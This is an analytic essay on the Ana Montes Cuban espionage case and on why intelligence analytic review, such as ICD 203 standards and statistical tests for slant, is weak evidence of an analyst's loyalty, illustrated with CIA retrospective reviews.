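# The Ana Montes espionage case and the limits of analytic review for detecting disloyal analysts

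## Who Ana Montes was and what she did

Ana Belén Montes (born 1957) is a former American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba from the mid-1980s until FBI agents arrested her on 21 September 2001. For almost all of that time she worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of intelligence on foreign militaries, and from 1993 she handled its Cuba account. Her supervisors thought her work was excellent and gave her awards for it. She was eventually caught by investigators searching for a Cuban agent, not by readers of her assessments. Her case therefore raises the question of how much an analyst's work can reveal about the analyst's loyalty.

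The fullest public account of her career is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), which the House intelligence committee requested in 2003. The Inspector General's staff reviewed more than 250,000 pages of records and over 40 transcripts of Montes's debriefings, and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former officials. It is a good source with large gaps. Before its release, government censors blacked out the main conclusions in the summary, most of the story of the search for her, and the dated lists of her travel and awards. Some witnesses no longer remembered the 1980s well, and some paper records had disappeared. The staff examined how security and counterespionage had performed, not whether her assessments were sound. A separate, classified damage assessment, finished in January 2005, counted the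 secrets she gave away.

### The agency and the job

The DIA works for the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. Many intelligence organizations specialize in one method of collection, such as recruiting human agents, intercepting communications, or taking pictures from aircraft and satellites. An all-source analyst reads what all of them produce on one subject and has to decide what it means as a whole.

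The Inspector General describes the intelligence process as a cycle. Officials identify what they do not know, collectors gather information about it, analysts interpret that information, the agency sends the result to its customers, and the customers' reactions start the next round. If the question is whether Cuba's air force can still fly, the raw material might be an agent's account of fuel shortages, an intercepted order for spare parts, a photograph of a runway and a diplomat's cable. The analyst compares these reports, discounts some, and writes a judgment that somebody in the Pentagon can use. That judgment is called finished intelligence, to distinguish it from the raw reports.

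An analyst in this job is very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. She sees her government's judgments, the reports behind them and the list of things it still wants to find out. She also writes and briefs, so she could slant what her government believes. Whether Montes did so is much harder to establish than whether she stole secrets.

American agencies check analysts and their work in three ways. In analytic review, reviewers judge whether an assessment's sourcing, reasoning, objectivity and accuracy hold up, before or after publication. They can correctly conclude that a paper is good without learning whether its author is meeting a Cuban intelligence officer. In personnel vetting, officials use background investigations and interviews to decide whether a person may have access to secrets. In counterintelligence, officers try to find and stop foreign services' operations, including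 the agents those services have inside American agencies. The presidential order that defines counterintelligence, quoted in *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017), also includes deceiving and exploiting those services.

### Recruitment and career

Montes was the daughter of an Army doctor from Puerto Rico and grew up mostly in the United States. In December 1979, after college, she became a clerk typist at the Justice Department, in an office that handled appeals under the Freedom of Information Act. She soon rose to paralegal and helped decide which records the department could release. The job came with top-secret access, and officials from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency argued in front of her about what had to stay secret.

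From September 1982 to the spring of 1984 she also took graduate classes at Johns Hopkins University, where she grew angry about American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Most of the students and professors around her felt much the same. One student was working for Cuban intelligence as an access agent, someone who finds and introduces likely recruits. In the summer of 1984 this student asked Montes to meet friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. The person she met was an intelligence officer at Cuba's mission in New York. Over dinner in New York in December 1984, Montes agreed without hesitating to work through the Cubans to help Nicaragua. In March 1985 she flew to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague, and the Cuban service trained her in clandestine work. American prosecutors have since charged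 Marta Rita Velazquez over the introduction; according to the Justice Department's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee*, she also helped Montes get into the DIA.

Whether Montes or the Cubans chose the DIA is still unclear. Montes repeatedly and vehemently told her debriefers that the Cubans had not sent her there, but her lawyer had told prosecutors during plea negotiations that they directed her to the agency and helped with her application. She also applied to the Naval Investigative Service, which turned her down, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and a research division of the Library of Congress. These applications are consistent with either account, and the Inspector General left the question open. Either way, the Cubans had already recruited and trained her when she started at the DIA in September 1985, so her colleagues had never known her when she was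 loyal and could not have noticed the change.

She did not yet know much about the military. "I did not know the difference between a corporal and a colonel," she told her debriefers. Her first subject was El Salvador, and early in 1987 the agency sent her there for five weeks and to Guatemala for one. Over the next two years she wrote a series of research papers on both countries that her supervisor said policy makers had praised. Meanwhile she was reporting to Havana. At first she took the train to New York to see her handlers, but the trips worried her and she asked for a handler in Washington. From about January 1986 until late 1998 she met one in or near the city every two or three weeks.

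In 1990 the DIA moved her to Nicaragua, an assignment she later called ironic, since Nicaraguans elected Violeta Chamorro president that same year and her original grievance lost its object. She kept passing the Cubans material on Nicaragua while she looked for a way onto the Cuba account, and she got it in February 1993. (The FBI's affidavit for her arrest gives 1992, but its author did not yet have her debriefings to work from.)

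Montes received the DIA's Meritorious Civilian Service Award in December 1990 and later the National Intelligence Certificate of Distinction, one of the highest awards the Director of Central Intelligence could give. George Tenet, then the deputy director, presented the certificate, and the citation praised her for fostering "a collegial strategy among analysts" on Cuba. According to a 2013 Washington Post feature, reprinted in The Tico Times as *A most dangerous spy*, the Cubans also gave her a medal, which she could not take home. She told her debriefers that the American awards had embarrassed her somewhat. Analysts and managers outside the Defense Department rated her lower than her own agency did. Some who knew her found her rigid and emotional about Latin America, and behind her back they called her "la otra", the outsider.

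In November 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which produces strategic assessments for the whole government, approved her for a research fellowship starting in January. She never took it up, because by then DIA investigators had matched her to the profile of an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI arrested her at work ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because the DIA's director wanted the matter settled before the bombing of Afghanistan began.

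### How she worked

Montes decided early not to take classified papers out of the building, because guards inspected bags at random and she did not want to leave a trail. She memorized what she read and wrote it up at home. In later years she typed the material into a laptop, encrypted it, saved it on a floppy disk and handed the disk over at a meal. Peter Lapp, one of the FBI agents on the case, describes these meetings in OnCubaNews' *Heroes, Moles and Villains* as nothing more than "a long lunch in a Chinese restaurant".

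Montes received instructions by shortwave radio, according to FBI agent Stephen McCoy's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants*. A Cuban station broadcast a woman reading groups of numbers in Spanish. Montes typed the numbers into her laptop, and a program on a separate disk turned them into Spanish text. Anyone could hear the broadcast, but it was very hard to decode without the program. On a copy of her hard drive, the FBI found 150 five-digit groups that matched, in the same order, a broadcast of 6 February 1999. For urgent messages, she called a pager from a pay phone and entered a code. FBI agents saw her still doing this on 16 September 2001, the same day they saw her talking on a mobile phone.

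Montes was equally careful at work. She believed that the DIA could trace what employees looked up, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her duties. She told the Cubans that she would not go after material outside those duties or report on countries that did not interest her. She also tried not to say or write anything at work that she could not support with available intelligence. As a result, she left very few irregularities in the office. The incriminating material was in her apartment, where her laptop still held about eleven pages of a handler's message, including the instruction to run a wiping program after every radio message or disk.

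Some of this account comes from Montes herself and is favorable to her. She maintained that the Cubans did not direct her and that she decided what to give them. In the recovered message, however, her handler welcomes her coming attendance at a military exercise and hopes it will deal with contingency plans and specific targets in Cuba, which he describes as priorities. McCoy concluded that the Cubans had tasked her. The handler also tells her not to hand over "printed or photographed material" for the time being, an instruction that seems odd if she worked only from memory. She did photograph one set of papers, her own security file, which the DIA had lawfully released to her in response to a Privacy Act request in 1992. The Inspector General found no evidence that she ever carried classified documents out on her person, and the handler's instruction does not prove that she did. Still, nobody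 watched her for most of those years, and the claim that she relied only on memory rests heavily on her word.

There is little dispute that the Cubans covered some of Montes's expenses, and she said she would have refused a salary. In contrast, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994, reportedly took up to $2.5 million from Moscow, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI took more than $600,000. Montes lived frugally and had one modest apartment, so investigators looking for unexplained wealth would have found none.

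### Why she did it

Montes told the court at her sentencing, "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Spy Gets 25 Years*. She called American policy toward Cuba "cruel and unfair, profoundly unneighborly" and said she had felt obliged to help the island defend itself.

Montes said in her debriefings that the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 had fixed her view of US foreign policy, and that the Contra war had outraged her. She did not think Cuba threatened the United States. After the invasion of Panama and the collapse of Soviet aid to Castro, she thought the United States might well invade Cuba next, and that Havana had a right to know what was coming. She had first agreed to spy to help Nicaragua, but these concerns led her to spy for Cuba's own sake. She said she was not a Communist, though she admired Castro and thought his view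 of the world close to hers. She also said "They came to me," stressing that the Cubans had approached her.

Government analysts accepted that Montes spied partly out of hostility to US policy, but they also blamed a misguided sense of morality and an immature personality bent on retaliating against authority. A secret CIA profile, quoted in The Tico Times, traces that personality to her father, who beat his children. According to the CIA, the Cubans appealed to her vanity as much as her politics, persuading her that their country badly needed her. Her sister Lucy, an FBI translator who was also beaten, does not accept their childhood as an excuse and thinks Ana wanted to feel powerful.

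The psychological explanation for Montes's spying deserves some caution, because it was developed in hindsight and violent fathers are too common to distinguish spies from other people. The political explanation is better established, because the evidence for it was visible beforehand. Montes had openly criticized American policy as a student, and when an investigator asked about her loyalty in 1986, she replied that a citizen may disagree with her government. After that interview she was much more careful about what she said. Many colleagues still knew roughly where she stood on Nicaragua and Cuba, but the damage assessment team found that apparently none of them had thought her views extreme enough to worry about.

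### The plea, and what she gave away

Montes faced a possible death sentence before she pleaded guilty on 19 March 2002 to one count of conspiracy to commit espionage, in return for 25 years in prison without parole and five years of supervision afterward. The agreement also required her, for life, to answer the government's questions truthfully and to take polygraph tests on her answers. Her debriefings took place under this agreement, so she had a strong reason not to lie outright in them, but less reason to judge herself harshly. Judge Ricardo Urbina imposed the sentence on 16 October 2002 and, as The Washington Times (2002) reported, added 500 hours of community service. She left a federal prison in Fort Worth, Texas, on 6 January 2023, aged 65.

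What she betrayed is known with very different degrees of certainty. The firmest evidence is in the messages that McCoy quotes from her laptop. They show that she:

- gave the Cubans the true name of an American intelligence officer who was coming to Cuba under cover, after which her handler wrote that they had been waiting for him "with open arms";
- disclosed details of a special access program, a category of secret with tighter controls than its classification alone would require, into which the DIA had briefed her in May 1997;
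- reported what American intelligence knew about the location, number and type of certain Cuban weapons.

The last item was useful because Cuba knew where its own weapons were but not which of them the Americans had spotted. With that information, a government can work out what the other side's sources can see, and hide the rest. The messages also concern a US Atlantic Command war game in December 1996, which the DIA confirmed she attended. The surviving text shows that the Cubans were interested in it, but not what she told them afterward. All of this comes from one computer that she bought in October 1996, eleven years into her work for Havana, so it can only be a sample.

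Her guilty plea went further than the affidavit. Golden reported in *Pentagon's Top Cuba Expert Pleads Guilty to Espionage* that she acknowledged in court revealing the identities of four undercover American officers. The US Attorney said all four were safe (Associated Press, 2002). Prosecutors also accused her of disclosing secrets too sensitive to describe in public, so outsiders cannot assess that charge.

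The most serious allegations came later, and no court has tested them. Michelle Van Cleave, who had been in charge of the damage assessment, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had "compromised all Cuban-focused collection programs" and that her information had probably contributed to the death or injury of American and allied fighters in Latin America. Van Cleave's account is more credible because she had seen the classified evidence, but she said only that a link to the deaths was likely. The Center for Free Cuba, an advocacy group, writes in *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight* that people believe Montes's information led to the deaths of 65 Salvadoran soldiers and at least one American in 1987. According to the summary in Rojas's *Unveiling Cuba's Espionage Legacy* (2026), a State Department report of July 2026 repeats a related charge, that Montes gave away the location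 of a secret military base in El Salvador. AFP's *US accuses Cuba of sweeping spy campaign, aiding American left* (2026) judged that the report contained "little new information".

The El Salvador allegation is at least possible. Montes was working on the country at the time, had spent five weeks there early in 1987, and was already meeting a handler every two or three weeks, so she had access and opportunity. The public record does not establish whether she passed on the information that got those soldiers killed.

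## What analytic review checks and how a disloyal analyst can pass it

For sixteen years Montes's supervisors and colleagues read her papers to judge their quality, as their job required, then edited them and sent them on.

### How review works

A draft usually goes first to the analyst's supervisor, who edits it and may send it back for better evidence or a more cautious claim. In the next stage, called coordination, analysts who cover the same subject in other offices and agencies read the draft and can object to a sentence, propose different wording or register a dissent. Senior reviewers read the result before it goes out. For formal assessments that give the joint view of all the agencies, the National Intelligence Council normally assigns the drafting and runs both coordination and review. That work can take months, according to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence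 Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025).

Editing and coordination predate Montes's career. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a 1967 dispute in which General William Westmoreland cut the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objection of CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The Tet Offensive a few months later showed how much the estimates had left out.

Three other parts of the present system did not exist in the 1990s: written standards that bind every agency, regular scoring of published work against them, and an ombudsman for all the agencies. They grew out of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the 11 September attacks and the agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The act also created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The director's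 office (ODNI) issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, its rules for analysis, in June 2007.

The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had only technical amendments since, one of which makes annual training compulsory. Under it, every product has to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine standards of tradecraft, the agencies' word for sound working method. A product should:

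1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgments;
3. separate the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
4. analyze alternatives;
5. be relevant to its customers and address what the findings imply;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed, or that they have not;
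8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

The rule on political independence comes closest to a test of loyalty. It forbids analysis shaped for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint," and a paper written to please Havana would break it. But a reviewer has to detect the violation from the paper itself. The accuracy standard depends on the author's good faith, since it defines success partly as the customer receiving the message the analyst meant to send, and clear writing does more harm when that message is meant to mislead.

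Reviewers score products after publication. Each agency grades a selection of its own products against the standards and reports to ODNI once a year. ODNI also chooses subjects or regions each year, grades products about them from across the agencies, and sends its findings to Congress.

ODNI's ombudsman handles complaints from analysts who think somebody has distorted their work. An analyst must first try her own agency's procedures, and can go to the ombudsman if those fail or would not keep her name confidential. The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate or open an inquiry. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, considers the post too weak because its holder reports up the same chain of command that may be pressuring the analyst.

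Surveys give some idea of the problem the ombudsman is meant to address. In a 2022 ODNI survey of one small agency, 17 of 163 respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year, and six of the 17 named a manager or supervisor as the main source. The CIA's ombudsman also runs an annual survey. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since President Trump returned to office. These complaints are about what other people do to an analyst's work, so an analyst who quietly distorts her own has no reason to make one.

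### Why good work is weak evidence of loyalty

The argument that products cannot vouch for their authors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers see a product and the evidence behind it. They do not see whom the author serves.
2. A loyal analyst and a disloyal one can write the same product from the same evidence.
3. Reviewers will then give both analysts the same verdict, so a favorable verdict is weak evidence that an author is loyal.

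The first premise is a little too strong. A supervisor sees the analyst every day, and colleagues in a coordination meeting see which sentences she fights for. One of Montes's senior supervisors knew that her politics leaned left and never questioned her loyalty. But these observations are about the person, so they would not change the grade on a paper, and a supervisor who took them seriously would have to pass them to security officers.

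Reviewers often see only part of the evidence. Most contributors to the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference first read the most important secret report at the only coordination meeting, and some key analysts and managers were not cleared to review the most controversial passages. Reviewers can also miss problems in how officials handle a product. Graders who applied Directive 203 to ODNI's 2020 products on threats to that year's election found no lack of objectivity. But a separate inquiry into how officials had edited and delayed some of the same products found politicization.

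The second premise clearly holds for a single paper, and it held for much of Montes's job. She could serve Havana by remembering what she read, and the best way to support that was to write what an able, loyal analyst would have written. Good papers brought her promotions, wider access and invitations to more meetings. The Department of Defense Inspector General treats her effort to write only what available intelligence could support as part of how she learned to be a spy. So this habit, which Directive 203 now requires of every analyst, helped her avoid attention.

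The praise Montes's work received makes it believable that she tried not to write anything the evidence couldn't support. But that rule would not have stopped her from leaving out conclusions the evidence did support.

The premise is less plausible for a spy whose task is to influence policy. To have any influence, she must at some point write something her loyal colleague would not have written, and a reviewer could in principle find the difference. This is harder when the evidence supports a wide range of conclusions, as it does on most questions worth an intelligence agency's time.

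A clean review is weak evidence that an analyst is loyal. Suppose that 95% of loyal analysts' papers pass review, that 90% of disloyal analysts' papers do, and that one analyst in 1,000 is disloyal. After one clean paper, the chance that its author is disloyal falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,055. These percentages are invented, but any pair of similar pass rates gives a similarly small change. A long run of clean papers is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because an analyst who has learned how to get one paper through review can get the next one through in the same way.

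### Tilting a judgment without a false statement

An analyst of the Cuban armed forces who wants Washington to underrate them has at least six ways to try, even if, like Montes, she writes only what she can support. Reviewers can notice some of these much more easily than others.

A disloyal analyst can start with her choice of topics. She might write careful papers on fuel shortages and grounded aircraft but never write one on Cuba's intelligence service. Each paper would pass, because reviewers grade only the papers that are written. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments, and a manager who compared a year's output with the agency's priorities might notice the gap. But managers and policy makers set much of an analyst's agenda, so they may have caused the gap themselves.

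Selecting among reports is riskier for her. Suppose ten credible reports bear on whether Cuban pilots still train. Seven suggest that they have stopped, and three describe night flights. A paper that cites only the seven can mislead even if every sentence is true. The directive requires authors to acknowledge significant contrary information, so reviewers can catch the omission, but only if they have access to the other three reports and time to look for them. A colleague at another agency who already knows the reports is more likely to object than an editor who checks that each footnote supports its sentence.

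A disloyal analyst can also shade the wording of likelihood and confidence. The directive defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55. If our analyst privately puts the chance of a Cuban deployment at 58 percent, she needs to shade her view by only three points to move it down a category. Reviewers can ask what supports the word she chose, and they can catch a gross mismatch. But the evidence almost never fixes a probability to within three points, and honest reviewers disagree by whole categories. In 2016 the CIA and FBI had high confidence in a judgment about Vladimir Putin's aims, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence in it.

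Reviewers can quickly see whether a paper discusses alternatives, but it is harder for them to judge whether those are the right ones. A disloyal analyst can make the harmless explanation her main judgment and mention the threatening one as a remote possibility, or she can choose a weak alternative and refute it. An editor without deep knowledge of Cuba will see that the paper meets the requirement to discuss alternatives. The best protection is again a well-informed colleague who asks during coordination why a third explanation is missing.

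Collection requirements are a more serious weakness. Analysts help decide what human agents, intercepts and satellites should look for. If the disloyal analyst gives Cuban special forces a low priority, few reports on them will arrive, and a year later she can write truthfully that there is little sign of activity. A reviewer who compares her paper with the evidence will find that they match. This also undermines the comparison of two analysts working from the same evidence, because the disloyal one helped determine what was collected. People who manage collection could notice the problem if they asked why a subject had dropped off the list, but those who grade finished papers could not. Montes had this opportunity because she helped draw up the national directives for human intelligence collection on Cuba.

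A spy can also distort the evidence analysts rely on by helping a foreign government hide things, as Montes's messages about Cuban weapons could have done. Every honest analyst may then underestimate Cuba, and reviewers will find that their papers accurately reflect the available reports.

Reviewers have the least to check when analysis is briefed orally. A briefer can stress one paragraph of a sound paper, skip the caveats, or answer a question with a shrug. Lewis (2005), in *Kerr Report*, quotes a 2004 study of the Iraq failure led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence. The briefers in that case were loyal, but Kerr's group thought that their close personal contact with policy makers, without the usual written caveats, had probably given the policy makers "a greater sense of certainty" than the facts supported. In the 2022 ODNI survey, three of the 17 people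 who reported distortion said that the worst case was somebody mischaracterizing their analysis to a customer. Montes was known as a skilled briefer. She briefed Nicaragua's president-elect and leaders of Congress, and in 1996 she spent about two weeks supporting a Joint Staff task force after Cuban fighters shot down two planes belonging to the exile group Brothers to the Rescue.

### Looking for a pattern over time

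An analyst who does any of this for years ought to leave a pattern, which is the best reply to the argument that products cannot reveal loyalty. One shaded probability proves nothing, but it would be hard to explain away two hundred that were all shaded in Cuba's favor. Reviewers would look for slant, meaning a consistent tilt in an analyst's judgments toward one side's interest, whether or not any single statement is false.

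The reply is right in principle. Whether it helps in practice depends on how big the slant is and how many judgments reviewers can check against what really happened. Suppose that honest analysts understate a threat in 20% of their judgments, because the work is difficult, and that a careful disloyal analyst does so in 25%. Reviewers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The number of judgments they need is approximately

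$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.8416\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ is the honest rate, 0.20, and $p_1$ is the disloyal rate, 0.25. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.8416 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The bracket equals 0.784 + 0.364 = 1.148, whose square is 1.319. Dividing this by 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, gives about 528 judgments.

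Someone must later learn whether each of the 528 judgments was true. For many judgments, nobody does. For example, an analyst may call a deployment unlikely, and it may then not happen for reasons that nobody in Washington ever discovers. Assuming an analyst makes 25 checkable judgments a year, which may be generous, reviewers would need 21 years to collect 528. Montes covered Cuba for about eight and a half years. At that rate she would have made about 215 checkable judgments, and the test would have missed a slant of this size slightly more than half the time.

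The calculation also understates the reviewers' difficulty, because it assumes they know an honest analyst's error rate exactly. If they had to estimate it from one loyal colleague with the same number of judgments, they would need almost 1,100 judgments from each analyst, or about 44 years of work. If an agency ran the original test on 1,000 honest analysts, about 25 would appear by chance to be understating threats.

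Reviewers can detect a heavier slant sooner. If the disloyal analyst understates the threat 40% of the time, they need only 36 judgments, which they could have in a year and a half. So the reply succeeds against a crude or greedy spy. A patient spy can keep her slant too small for reviewers to detect during her career, though she will have less influence. Counting errors will also never catch a spy who saves her slant for the one judgment that matters, perhaps in the week of a crisis, and writes honestly the rest of the time.

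A direct comparison would be more sensitive than a count. Reviewers could give a second analyst the same reports without showing her the first analyst's conclusions, then see where the two disagree. This removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others, but it doubles the work, and agencies have few people who know a subject like the Cuban military well enough. Testers can make a similar comparison with an AI model with far less effort, by asking it the same question twice and changing only who stands to gain.

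Even if reviewers are sure they have found a slant, they still do not know its cause. One of the many Johns Hopkins students who shared Montes's anger about Nicaragua could have joined the DIA, served it loyally and underrated the threat from Cuba out of conviction. In 2020 some American analysts of China appeared reluctant to put forward their work on Chinese election influence because they disagreed with the administration's policies and did not want to supply arguments for them. Their reluctance suited Beijing, but nothing suggests they were working for it. Analysts may also slant their work consistently because they are cautious about their careers, know their boss's opinion or want to stand by their earlier papers. The same difficulty applies to Montes's own disputed assessments of Cuba.

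### What two recent CIA reviews found

In May 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered a review of the assessment of Russian interference that American agencies had completed on 30 December 2016. CIA (2025) described the reviewers as career professionals with decades of experience. They had the original emails and raw intelligence, which graders of finished papers do not usually get, so their work gives a good idea of what a determined retrospective review can find.

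They called the assessment "defensible" overall and praised it for drawing on 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, being frank about gaps, and showing more rigor than most. They mainly criticized one judgment, that Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, but the assessment emphasized only one secret report in support, and one official said of a key clause in that report that "five people read it five ways." The assessment explored no alternatives. It also cited part of a credible report but omitted information in it that conflicted with the judgment. That information, along with a few other reports that the assessment did not cite, suggested that Putin cared less about who won.

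A disloyal analyst might omit a report, overstate confidence or leave out alternatives, but the CIA's reviewers blamed these flaws in this case on haste, secrecy and interference by agency heads. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it formally with other agencies. Agency heads also insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia, although the CIA's senior Russia managers objected. The drafters consistently said nobody had pressed them toward particular conclusions. These findings came out more than eight years late, partly because CIA officers had thought the usual after-action review too politically sensitive to hold.

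Ratcliffe announced that intelligence leaders had "manipulated intelligence" to get Trump, which goes well beyond what his reviewers wrote. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, answers that the reviewers criticized a process without refuting its conclusion. The political scientist Brian Taylor likewise says, in the Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia’s Support* (2025), that they did not address the underlying evidence. This is mostly fair, but the omitted reporting on Putin's ambivalence is evidence, and it bears on the conclusion as well as the process. DiResta's better point is that later investigations, which examined the Russian operation's own posts and accounts, found that it had favored Trump. The judgment can be right even though the analysts overstated their confidence in it.

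Years earlier, in 2018, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee from both parties had concluded that the same assessment "reflects proper analytic tradecraft" despite the short deadline, PBS reported. So two informed groups judged the same paper by the same directive and came to noticeably different conclusions about its quality.

The second case is harder to assess. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 products from the previous decade. According to CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders appointed by the president, had selected them from hundreds, and an internal review under the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. The agency released three in redacted form: a 2015 paper on pressure against LGBT activists in the Middle East and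 North Africa, a 2020 paper on pandemic shortages of contraceptives and their economic effects, and a 2021 paper on women's role in white violent extremism. Each was published under a different president, one of them Trump.

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes him as saying he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence." Sen. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that intelligence professionals should make these decisions, not political appointees (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three papers and disagreed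 with the agency. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he writes that they contain clear judgments, cite their reporting and recommend no policy. He adds that analysts follow the questions policy makers ask, so a paper's topic does not prove bias.

These people are partly judging different things. Cotton's complaint is about substance and relevance, the CIA's is about political independence, and O'Neill's defense is mainly about sourcing and argument. A paper can do well on one of these and badly on another. O'Neill is right that a politically sensitive topic does not show that the analyst is biased. But analysis can also be tilted through the choice of topics, and reviewers can't rule that out by reading one paper at a time. They would need to know what policy makers had asked for and what the analysts had passed over to write these papers, and the CIA has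 released neither.

The CIA's announcement does not identify a faulty sentence or a missing source in any of the three papers, and the public cannot read the other 16. Curlee, who calls the charge of bias unsupported, wants Congress to require the agency to write a rationale for every recall, send it to the intelligence committees, and preserve any dissents. Members could then at least check the stated fault against the paper.

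## Whether Montes slanted her assessments

Many accounts claim that Montes not only stole secrets but also persuaded Washington that Cuba was harmless. That accusation mixes two questions, whether she had influence and whether she slanted her work. She had influence if policy makers and fellow analysts adopted her views, as they might adopt any respected specialist's. She slanted her work only if those views favored Havana more than a loyal analyst's would have on the same evidence. There is fairly good public evidence of her influence, but the public evidence of slant consists of a couple of disputed judgments, and most of the argument is about one short paper.

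### The 1998 report on the Cuban threat

In November 1997 Congress ordered a review of the threat that Cuba posed to the United States. Defense Secretary William Cohen assigned it to the DIA and sent the result to Congress on 6 May 1998, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary Cohen Forwards Cuban Threat Assessment to Congress* (1998).

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998) described a military that had deteriorated badly when Soviet aid stopped. Cuba had cut its military budget and its forces by about half since 1989, leaving between 50,000 and 65,000 regular troops. It had no working submarines, perhaps a little over a dozen warships fit for combat, and probably fewer than two dozen usable MiG fighters. Most of the army's equipment was in storage, and the army generally could not fight in units larger than a battalion. The DIA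 concluded that these forces posed a "negligible conventional threat" to the United States or Cuba's neighbors.

Other parts of the report are less reassuring than its reputation suggests. The DIA wrote that Cuban intelligence work against the United States had suffered little, and that Cuba had shared intelligence with American adversaries. It judged that Cuba's laboratories could support an offensive biological weapons program, at least at the research and development stage. It considered another mass migration unlikely as long as conditions on the island stayed stable. A spy who wanted only to reassure her readers would have had good reason to leave out the passage on Cuban intelligence, though other agencies would surely have noticed the gap.

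Cohen was more worried than his analysts, though he did not dispute the judgment about conventional forces. His cover letter, the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), listed concerns about Cuban spying, the possible threat to nearby islands, Castro's repression, instability after Castro, biological agents, and accidents at the Juragua nuclear plant.

Anyone slanting this DIA paper would have found it easier to slant the statements about what Cuba's leaders wanted than the counts of ships and aircraft, which other agencies could compare with their own reporting. The DIA listed intelligence services directed at the United States among strengths that were "essentially defensive in nature." It wrote that Havana had "acted with restraint" during exile ceremonies since the 1996 aircraft shootdown, and that Cuba had little reason for military activity beyond protecting its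 territory and political system.

All of this fits Montes's own opinion that Cuba was only defending itself. But a loyal analyst who had watched two years of ceremonies pass without another attack might have used the same words. Although Cohen did not know that a Cuban agent worked on the subject, he corrected the impression in his letter by pointing out that Cuban authorities had miscalculated before and had shown no remorse for the four deaths.

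### How much of the report was hers

The published report names no author, and accounts of Montes's part in it vary. In the Lexington Institute's *“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, Philip Peters, a Cuba specialist who knew her, writes only that she worked on it. Ronald Radosh wrote in March 2002 that she had produced a first draft so soft that Cohen toughened it. In 2013, Frank Calzon called it her report. The Center for a Free Cuba has reprinted Radosh's and Calzon's articles.

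Montes plausibly wrote the first draft, since she was the DIA's senior analyst on the subject. But nobody has published that draft, and Radosh gives no source for his account of how it was toughened. He also attributes the sentence about biological weapons research to Cohen, although it is in the DIA's report.

Some outside evidence supports the idea that the text changed. In late March 1998 the Associated Press' *Cuban Military Weak, Report Says* relayed a Miami Herald story about a classified version, which was due in Congress that Tuesday and played down the risks from chemical and biological weapons. Cohen delivered the report about five weeks late, and the published version contains the warning about biological weapons research. Somebody may have added the warning during those weeks, or it may have been there all along and the Herald's summary was imprecise.

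Radosh mentions reports that the draft had urged American and Cuban forces to cooperate in the region. That would be a more suspicious thing for Montes to have written, because intelligence analysts are not supposed to recommend policy. However, the Associated Press attributed the wish for more contact to senior defense officials, and the published report makes no recommendation. Radosh may have merged the officials' wishes with the analysts' draft.

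Anything Montes wrote had to be accepted by many other people. According to Cohen's letter, the DIA coordinated the assessment with the National Intelligence Council, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. Cohen's office separately consulted the Joint Staff, the US Southern Command, the National Security Council and the State Department's Latin America bureau. General Charles Wilhelm, who led the Southern Command, then said publicly that he did not consider Cuba's armed forces a threat to the United States.

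With eight bodies involved, the report is unlikely to have flatly contradicted the evidence. But their agreement was not eight independent judgments, because they were all responding to a DIA text, they shared many sources, and some of their staff knew Montes and talked to her about Cuba.

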